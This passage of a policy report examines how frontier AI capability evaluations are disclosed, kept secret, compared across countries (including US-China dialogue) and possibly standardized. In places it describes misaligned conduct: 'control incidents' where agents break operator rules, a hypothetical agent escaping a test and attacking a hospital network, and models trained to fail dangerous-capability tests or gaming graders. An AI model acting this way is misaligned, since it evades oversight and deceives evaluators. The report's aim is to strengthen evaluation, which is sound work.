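On 16 October, the centre and two security agencies also asked developers to report "control incidents" that occur during testing. In these incidents, an AI agent breaks its operator's rules or security measures by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should also report near-misses. Reporting is voluntary unless the law requires it.

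UK AISI has published some of its results, but the British government did not name all the models in its October 2026 tests, as The Indian Express noted. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many tests end without a public report, nor can they see how much the institute shares with the rest of the Network. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others, and keep reviewing the decision as circumstances change.

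### Tests that are themselves secret

The voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 relies on a classified test of cyberattack capabilities. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials finished the framework by the August deadline. If a model crosses a classified threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks for a month of access before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

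The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because no outside expert can catch a mistake. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, but the extra check would take time. Other countries still couldn't tell how the American threshold relates to OpenAI's "Critical", because they can read only OpenAI's definition.

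Secrecy is strictest in work on nuclear weapons, where developers can't legally hold much of the knowledge needed to write a good test. Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, the agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, so even the developer doesn't see the full results.

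The agency also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, classified at a level that let the company's engineers read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear power or medicine. In August 2025 the company reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and said it planned to share the approach with the Forum. Other developers could copy it without learning any secrets. But they couldn't find out whether their own models score higher than Claude on knowledge of nuclear weapons, because neither Anthropic nor the agency publishes the scores.

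### Open or cautious by default

Most results are less secret than this, and testers have to decide what to publish. In July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argued for being as open as possible and withholding only selected details. It argued that people need to know a test's purpose and method, the model's settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest before they can trust a score, compare it or base a decision on it. Openness also lets other researchers find flaws in the test.

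The institute would withhold dangerous datasets, insights from adversarial tests that could help attackers, and test questions that later models might memorize. Testers could still describe how they made and checked a dangerous dataset, and perhaps include artificial examples. They could send working jailbreaks to the developer or to the Network's institutes.

The Frontier Model Forum instead has three tiers for sharing information about biology tests, and information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't do harm. The first tier is public. The second is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. The third is usually for the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies.

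The two approaches agree in clear cases. For example, both would publish a test's purpose and keep a working jailbreak from the public. They can differ in doubtful cases, such as the details of how testers drew out a model's abilities, known as elicitation. The Forum puts these details in the second tier because they could help attackers do the same, though many of the experts it consulted wanted them public. Yet elicitation is one of the main reasons two tests of the same model disagree. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that testers publish the hours they spent and their general approach, such as whether the model had tools.

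How much to publish can also depend on the result. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model can't do something dangerous, since the claim needs checking and there is less to hide. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. This is sensible, but readers who know the rule can take an unusually short report as a hint that the testers found something.

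A tiered report gives each audience information it can use, but readers of the public tier still have to trust that the hidden tiers support the summary.

### The STREAM standard

Most public reports could disclose much more without revealing dangerous details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, written after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and marked it, elicitation, the model's performance, the performance of people or another baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Readers can give a report full, half or no credit on each criterion. Developers get no credit for details that appear only in the benchmark's original paper and not in the model's own report.

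McCaslin and colleagues show how to publish a dangerous test question safely, using a sample that asks for a laboratory protocol but has the pathogen and the property to change blacked out. Readers can still see what kind of answer is required, and a note tells them how difficult the question is relative to the rest of the test. A developer that has to withhold a detail altogether can show it to an independent body, such as a testing institute, and publish that body's statement. The statement is evidence that someone outside the company saw the detail, but readers have to rely on that person's judgment of it.

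STREAM doesn't cover red-teaming or uplift studies. It measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer that honestly described a useless test could get full marks.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report met the criterion fully or in part for at least one test. No report met the other seven. None included a sample question, a full description of elicitation, or a statement of what results would have proved its conclusions wrong. All three researchers had helped write the standard. The reports came out before it did, so the findings describe ordinary practice rather than companies breaking a rule.

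The reports also differed in how they presented results from the same benchmark. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models solve problems in laboratory procedures. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Readers comparing the three models had to find the missing numbers elsewhere.

The format OpenAI chose also hid an improvement. OpenAI asked models to pick one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio, the biosecurity organization behind the test, later used a harder format that required every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Without a note on the format, someone who saw 59% in one report and 44% in another, both for o3, could easily think the scores came from different models.

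### Comparing models on a secret test

Outsiders can't rerun a test whose questions are secret, however well it is reported, but they can compare models if one organization gives every model the same questions. DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, has 600 questions that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. The roughly 30 frontier models that Scale tested generally scored about 50%, and the best scored about 67% (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). If the questions have stayed secret, the models can't have got these scores by memorizing the answers. Outsiders still have to trust that the answer key is right and that the questions measure something an attacker would need.

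Test questions are also hard to keep secret from developers, because a tester who uses a developer's servers has to send the questions there. SecureBio bans companies from training on its tests and doesn't give them the solutions. It reports only overall statistics, so a developer can't work out which tasks to train its model on. It also keeps a holdout set, a separate group of tasks that it doesn't share with any outside organization. If a model does much better on the other tasks than on the holdout set, it may have been trained on those other tasks.

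A small holdout set may not be enough to show this. Suppose a model solves 60% of 200 ordinary tasks and 46% of 50 holdout tasks. The standard error of the difference is about 7.9 points, so the 14-point gap is only 1.8 standard errors and could be due to chance. With 200 holdout tasks, the same gap would be 2.8 standard errors. Even then, the testers would need to check that the holdout tasks weren't harder, for example by giving both sets to an older model. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar training material, which gives the Canadian institute another reason to withhold a large share of the questions.

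A trusted tester can make comparisons that rival companies can't, since it sees several companies' models but doesn't sell one. SecureBio asks for a version of each model without safety filters or safety training. It lets the developer read the report first and point out confidential business information, but not remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether this affects its conclusions. Some companies cover the cost of the tests. SecureBio discloses this and never accepts payment that depends on the result. These rules make a favourable report more credible, but readers still depend on SecureBio's skill, its honesty and the access it got.

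### Cryptographic commitments

A developer can also prove that it didn't change a secret test after seeing the results. Before the test, it puts the questions, the marking scheme and the score it would consider dangerous into one file. It adds a long random number and publishes the file's hash. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents and checking their guesses against the hash. Later, an inspector with permission to see the file computes its hash and compares it with the published one. A match shows that the file hasn't changed.

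A matching hash doesn't show that the test was good or that the developer ran it on the right model. A developer could also publish ten hashes and later reveal only the file that makes its model look best. Listing every commitment in a public register and requiring the developer to account for each one could prevent this.

If each question has its own hash, the inspector can check a random sample while the rest stay secret. If 20 of 200 questions are badly flawed, a random sample of 20 has about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. Institutes could also use commitments in joint tests. Each would publish a hash of its score before seeing the others' scores, so none could change its score to match without being detected. SecureBio's published rules don't include commitments, and there seems to be no public example of a dangerous capability assessment that uses them.

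### A biology result in three parts

Suppose Heron's developer hires an outside evaluator to find out whether the model can help a novice solve problems in the laboratory. The evaluator writes 200 questions and gives them to a group of specialists, who average 55%. The developer announces beforehand that a lower score from Heron would be strong evidence that the model lacks this skill. Heron scores 68%. During the work, the evaluator also finds a jailbreak that gets the public version to answer questions it should refuse. The developer could divide the result like this:

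| Part | Contents | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The purpose of the test; the number and type of questions; one question with the organism and procedure blacked out; Heron's version and safeguard settings; the score, with a margin of about 6.5 points; the specialists' average; the hours spent on elicitation; a warning that written answers aren't laboratory work | Everyone |
| Restricted | The full attack scenario; the prompts, tools and extra training used to draw out Heron's abilities; scores for each type of problem; a detailed interpretation | Testing institutes, selected researchers and other developers |
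| Secret | All the questions and answers; the data used for the extra training; the jailbreak | The developer, the evaluator and, where necessary, national security agencies |

The public part shows that Heron did better than the specialists and needs further testing, but not whether it is more dangerous than a rival that scored 60% on another company's test. Canada's institute could use the restricted part to judge whether the two companies put similar effort into elicitation, and could ask the evaluator to give both models the same questions. Norway doesn't belong to the Network, so its officials might see only the public part unless another government passed on the rest.

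The division can change over time. Once the developer has fixed the jailbreak, it can describe the flaw to more people. The Forum also suggests releasing such details after a set period, for example 12 months. But the questions have to stay secret as long as anyone uses the test. If Heron had scored 30%, the developer could have published more of the restricted part, and outsiders would have had good reason to ask for it.

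## China's part in common assessment

China is also outside the Network, so its officials would have no regular way to see the restricted part of Heron's report. This matters because Chinese companies make many of the most capable models that anyone can download. Foreign institutes can test those models without permission and have done so repeatedly. Chinese researchers have published frameworks and tests, but no Chinese body has the same role as UK AISI or CAISI.

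### Who assesses frontier risks in China

China's closest equivalent to a testing institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese universities, AI laboratories and think tanks announced in February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), the foreign institutes left China out when they formed their network, and CnAISDA was China's way to take part in international discussions. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, presented CnAISDA as China's counterpart to those institutes.

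So far the association has mostly represented China abroad. In 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for an "AI safety supervision system", and many observers expected a body that would test frontier models at home. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the association as more of an engagement platform, not yet set up for significant research or testing. CnAISDA does plan to continue research on frontier safety evaluation and promote safety standards, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG, Xue's institute.

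Several other bodies do parts of the work:

| Body | What it is | Part in assessment |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 | National committee for cybersecurity standards | Writes technical requirements for public chatbots, and voluntary guidance on wider risks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research laboratory | Tests frontier models for severe risks and publishes results |
| Concordia AI | Consultancy on AI safety | Wrote a risk framework with the Shanghai laboratory |
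| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Research institute led by Zeng Yi | Publishes safety benchmarks |
| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | Association of companies and researchers | Published safety commitments, including red-teaming, which 17 companies signed in December 2024 |

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that Beijing still lacks a "clearly empowered" evaluator of frontier risks. The internet regulator, several ministries and the army all have a stake in the subject. In Washington, too, no single institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation. Officials in either country who wanted to compare biology results would therefore have trouble finding the right person to ask in the other.

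### Two voluntary frameworks

TC260 published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in September 2025. It divides risks into those that come from the technology itself, those that arise when people use it, and wider effects on society. It also suggests grading a system's risk by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. A company can use the framework to decide which dangers to consider, but the framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical", a defined level of capability at which a developer must stop.

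The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, does have such levels. Testers consider the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables the harm. For example, a criminal gang might use a model from a public download site to find flaws in software. The same capability would be less worrying in a model that only a few vetted researchers could use.

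Testers then place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, below the "yellow line", a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Beyond the "red line", the developer must suspend development, deployment or both. The idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), whose title refers to a graph on which safety and capability rise together. The paper proposes the yellow line as an early warning to complement policies such as Anthropic's.

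The yellow and red zones resemble OpenAI's High and Critical levels, since in both frameworks the lower level calls for safeguards and the upper one for a halt. But the Chinese framework also considers who might use a model and how they could get access to it, while OpenAI defines its levels mainly by what a model can do. A model could therefore change zones after its developer published the weights, even if its OpenAI rating stayed the same.

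### What Chinese testers have published

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework to recent frontier models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between models. No model crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and wanted more detailed threat modelling before drawing further conclusions.

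This list of risks is closer to the EU Code's than to OpenAI's, because it includes persuasion. The laboratory also handled the biology result much as OpenAI did in its first statement about GPT-6 Astra, by publishing that it could not rule out a danger.

A zone rating is harder than a score to compare with a foreign result. Suppose the Shanghai laboratory rated a model yellow for cyberattacks, and UK AISI reported that the same model completed 3 of 10 runs in a cyber range. These results could agree or conflict, depending on where the laboratory set the threshold for yellow and how much computing power it allowed. The published ratings also date from July 2025, before a Chinese model completed a simulated attack on a whole company network.

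In February 2026 the Beijing institute added a benchmark for frontier risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a framework for both evaluation and governance. Foreigners can rerun such a benchmark more easily than they can reproduce a judgement about zones.

### Foreign tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025 under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to publish its evaluations. UK AISI began publishing comparisons in July 2026. Both institutes often report results as a lag, meaning how many months earlier the leading closed models, whose weights are private, performed equally well.

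| Model and developer | Tester | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, DeepSeek | CAISI | Several subjects combined | About 8 months behind |
| V4 Pro, DeepSeek | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months behind |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months behind |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | UK AISI | Cyber range | Just under 7 months behind |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | Both, jointly | Exploits and cyber range | Well behind; no lag in months |

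The two figures for V4 Pro come from tests with different scopes, so they don't contradict each other. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 on benchmarks from several fields, while UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyberattacks. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran the models ten times in its 32-step cyber range, with up to 100 million tokens per run. V4 Pro did worse in the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it was new. This puts V4 Pro more than seven months behind the frontier on that test, outside UK AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months.

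A lag in months also depends on when the leading models improve. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched the best models of February on the short tasks. But in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that UK AISI had ever seen. If no downloadable model caught up with Mythos Preview until April 2027, the lag would grow to a year. UK AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those advances.

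V4 Pro's lower price narrows the gap in a way that an estimate of its lag doesn't show. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run in the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so someone with $85 could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 76% of the time. The real chance could be far lower, and attempts with the same model often fail for the same reason. Still, giving both models the same token limit doesn't compare what an attacker could do with each for the same money.

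The joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is the most detailed. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks. The best American models reached it in 20 on average. In the cyber range, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack once in ten runs. This shows that K3 can complete the attack, but ten runs are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

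CAISI combines results from different benchmarks on one scale by estimating the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. Each 400-point increase on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of a group of tasks (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves about 91% (odds of 10 to 1). CAISI can use this method to compare models that have attempted different tasks, but K3's position is less certain than the others' because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

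The testers acknowledged other limits. They switched off the American models' external safeguards, which the public versions keep. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The range has no active defenders and was built with a route through the network. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

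Chinese readers have reason to be wary of CAISI's part in this work. NIST says the centre must also assess the state of international AI competition and "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems. Its report on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered censorship in four languages and download counts as well as cyber skills. Even if a government measures all these things honestly, a Chinese developer might reasonably see the report as part of a trade dispute.

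The ExploitBench result is easier to trust because both the benchmark and K3's weights are public. Moonshot or the Shanghai laboratory could rerun the test and publish a different number if they got one. Chinese testers can't rerun the American side of the comparison because they have no access to the leading closed models with safeguards switched off.

### The US-China dialogue

In 2024 a large American delegation met Chinese officials in Switzerland to discuss AI risk. According to people who attended, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back (Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026)). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally suspected a trap in any American proposal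 to limit a capability. But in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in spring 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first new dialogue took place that September during a round of trade negotiations. On 25 September, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents. China confirmed both the next day.

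The two governments do not even use the same name for their dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese text, which refers to an "AI Dialogue". The lack of a definition of "incident" matters more than the name, which makes little practical difference. The Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents should trigger a message or what the message should contain.

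On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Nine days later, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough on any subject. Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed that humans must remain involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

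The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, again as part of the trade talks (United Daily News). Shortly before that round, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before releasing a system. Holding the dialogue within the trade talks gives AI regular attention from senior officials, but also ties it to disputes over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

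### Wider forums

China has also proposed ways to cooperate that don't depend on Washington. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its proposed remit was broad and included access to AI for developing countries, so it might not work on dangerous capabilities.

The World Internet Conference, a Chinese body with close ties to the country's internet regulator, has made more specific proposals. *AI Safety in China* describes a report from the conference that recommends shared evaluation tools and testing platforms, cross-border warnings, and emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment. The report's proposals are not binding, but they overlap with the Paris declaration's promises of shared tools and early warning. In March 2026 the conference held a symposium in Beijing with more than 50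 experts to plan a further report on frontier risks.

China and the United States both belong to the UN, whose General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel reviews existing research but doesn't test models. Its reviews could help countries agree on terms and on the state of the evidence. A binding common test is much less likely, because Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

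### What rivals can share

Terms and general methods are the easiest to exchange, partly because many are already public. Chinese testers can download Inspect and read the Network's guide, and Americans can read the Shanghai framework. An exchange of "best practices" would therefore add little unless it went beyond published documents. Security interests interfere with sharing more, because a frank report of what a model can do to hardened systems would reveal what the government that tested it might be able to do.

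Even ordinary logs are sensitive between rivals, because one side could train on transcripts from the other's strongest model. There are already American accusations of intellectual property theft involving Chinese models, as DW reports, so a developer in San Francisco would probably refuse to send its transcripts to Shanghai.

CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory could compare their methods on a downloadable model without revealing a closed model or a secret test. Each could run Kimi K3 on ExploitBench with an agreed budget, and they could then compare logs to learn whether they measure the same thing. Because the exercise would cover only public tests, it would leave out most of the evidence on weapons and the strongest American models.

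Incident notices require less agreement about testing. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital network in China. Chinese officials would need to know when it happened, which systems were affected, whether the agent was still running, and how to stop it, but they wouldn't need the model's weights or prompts. A quick notice could keep them from mistaking the accident for an attack.

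Both governments would first have to learn of such incidents themselves. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Reporting escapes during tests to the US federal government is still voluntary. A company in California might have to tell the state within 15 days, but that is far too slow if a hospital is under attack.

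The recipient would also have to decide whether to believe the message. A government that had ordered an attack could claim that an agent had escaped, so a report of a real accident could look like a cover story. Logs would help settle the question but might also expose the model's abilities and the company's defences. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how the two sides protect such information.

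## Arguments for and against standardizing now

Standardizing means setting common terms, tests or thresholds that developers and governments then have to follow. American and Chinese testers could agree on how to run one public test without going that far. Supporters of early standards point to the problems caused by the present confusion. Critics doubt that anyone knows enough to write good rules, or worry about who would write them.

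### Better evidence at lower cost

The EU has already committed to standardizing. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) points out that the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Scientists have not yet agreed on what those are, and until they do, European officials must judge each developer's methods case by case.

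Officials also need to know which attacker a test assumes. Suppose one trial gives two hours to novices who rarely use AI, and another gives a week to biology graduates who use it daily. A difference in uplift could come from the people rather than the models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that nobody can compare such results without a common way to describe the attacker.

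The best reply to calls for comparable results is that such results can still be wrong. If every laboratory tested its models with the same 200 badly chosen questions, officials could rank the models precisely on something that doesn't matter. This is a good objection to standardizing the tests, but not to standardizing how laboratories describe them.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed perplexity as a very simple common measure, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would score lower. Developers would promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and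 monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity takes little computation, but laboratories would have to use the same text and allow for the different ways models divide it into fragments. It also doesn't measure what a model can do with pathogens, and a better harness can make a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity. It could therefore help decide when to test a model but couldn't replace the tests.

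*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that companies would save money if tests varied little between regions, even if some governments required them and others only recommended them. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the think tank CEPA, warns that competing government standards could leave companies with a patchwork of overlapping tests. However, only EU law requires testing for most of these dangers so far, so most of the savings would come later. Granados Hernández also reports that Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

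### A floor under the weakest developers

Frontier companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). A company can therefore look for an evaluator it expects to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to prevent this. A common test alone wouldn't be enough, because a company could still hire the evaluator least skilled at drawing out a model's capabilities.

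Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, make the most detailed case for a common minimum threshold. They argue that because outsiders often can't check companies' thresholds, a company can claim to be as careful as its rivals while using a weaker threshold, which puts pressure on those rivals to do the same. A common minimum, measured by a shared procedure, would reduce that pressure, and companies could still set stricter limits.

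Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disputes the need for this, arguing that laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. Companies lose customers and face lawsuits after an accident, but they would bear only part of the harm from a large attack. Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause partly because less careful rivals might carry on.

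For attacks that people carry out with a model's help, Anterola and colleagues base the minimum on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, expected harm rises to $180 million, so the model adds $80 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how the developer releases the model. The added harm would be $20 million if limited access cut it to a quarter, and $160 million if publishing the weights doubled it. The same capability could therefore be acceptable in one kind of release but not in another.

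The method needs better data than anyone has. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A rule that let a model add 0.1% to this total could therefore mean $100 million or $1 billion. They chose the other numbers in their cyber model as illustrations. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to propose any minimum. They had more success with automated AI research, where they measure the pace of progress instead of harm and propose a limit that covers the wording used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A numerical minimum is therefore feasible soonest for risks that don't require modeling an attack, and it is still not feasible for biological weapons, which are one of the main reasons for testing.

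### Countries without institutes

Common methods could also help countries that can't afford to develop their own. ITU describes a plan to link laboratories so that a test run in Nairobi would count the same in New York. An Atlantic Council essay published after UN talks in Geneva argues that institutes should exchange methods and data so that each country doesn't have to reinvent them. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would go further, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), by having countries such as India, Japan and Brazil share testing facilities and admit models to their combined markets only after testing and independent audits.

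The Atlantic Council essay also contains the best reply. Methods from a handful of countries don't always show how a model behaves elsewhere, and rich countries could end up exporting their rules. The essay therefore recommends a network in which regions develop their own expertise and contribute to shared minimum standards. Kenya would gain more from a common test if its institute could change and rerun the tasks than if it only received the scores.

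### An immature science and slow standards

According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), a standard normally needs a stable method that independent people can apply with consistent results. Testers can reduce the random variation in AI models' outputs by controlling the hardware and software, but the test may then no longer resemble ordinary use.

There are also doubts about what the tests show. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) says that nobody yet knows how to create tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. If governments made such a test official, people might trust a reassuring result more than they should.

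Supporters of standards can reply that some parts of testing are more mature than others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* acknowledged that there was little scientific consensus, but identified practices on which the Forum's members had started to agree. By September 2025, the Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* strongly supported covering tests of advanced models in international standards, with separate guidance for them. A failed attempt to agree can also be useful. For example, if experts found no biology test that they all trusted, funders would know that developing one needed money.

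Better statistics or measures may bring little benefit if testers haven't defined what the test is for or how to interpret the result, according to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviewed 52 studies and extracted 730 items on good practice.

The second problem is that traditional standards take years to update while AI changes within months, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that even Demis Hassabis, who proposed a standards body, wants testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". Brundage and colleagues suggest fixing the goals and letting the practices change. A standard could permanently require testers to look for the best performance a realistic attacker could get, and let experts revise the token budget often, as the OECD does with its chemical test methods. This is sensible, but the goal must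 be specific enough to rule out a low-effort test. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that rigid rules encourage box-ticking and that loose ones let companies shop for a favourable opinion.

### Training to the test

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, people improve the measure instead of the thing it stands for. Developers want high scores on most AI tests, but a developer that wants to avoid new safeguards has a reason to want a low score on a dangerous capability test. It could train the model to fail the kinds of questions in a known test while leaving most of the underlying knowledge intact.

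*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) warns that agents can game a test without ever having seen the answers, by learning the quirks of the simulated environment or the habits of the grader. A single worldwide test would increase the reward for gaming, because the same trick would work everywhere.

Testers can reduce the problem without giving up common tests. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without permission. They also suggest planting distinctive "canary" text among the questions, so that testers can later check whether a model was trained on them. These measures work better against copying than against a developer guessing what the test contains.

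### One shared test or three independent ones

Suppose any one test misses a real danger 20% of the time. If three countries all rely on the same test, they all miss the danger 20% of the time. If they use three tests that fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Out of 1,000 dangerous models, the shared test would miss 200 and the three independent tests would miss 8.

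More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of the three does so is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143, or 14.3%

Whether this is acceptable depends on what a government does after an alarm. If 50 of 1,000 models were dangerous, the three tests would flag nearly all of them, along with about 135 harmless ones. A government could reasonably examine all the flagged models more closely, but it shouldn't ban them all. If it acted only when at least two of the three tests flagged a model, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.7%, but it would miss 10.4% of the dangerous models.

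These figures assume full independence, which is rare. Laboratories that use the same tasks all miss the same dangerous skill if no task covers it. If they use the same harness, one bug lowers all their scores, and if they use the same grader, it makes the same mistakes for each of them. Suppose that in a share *c* of cases the tests have a common cause of error and all give the same result, and that otherwise they fail independently. The chance that all three miss a danger is then

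*c* × 0.2 + (1 − *c*) × 0.2³

| Share of cases with a common cause (*c*) | All three miss a danger | At least one gives a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| 25% | 5.6% | 11.9% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 20% | 5% |

Even a modest share of misses with a common cause removes much of the benefit of using several tests. If 25% of each test's misses have a common cause, the three tests together miss seven times as many dangers as fully independent tests would, though still far fewer than a single test.

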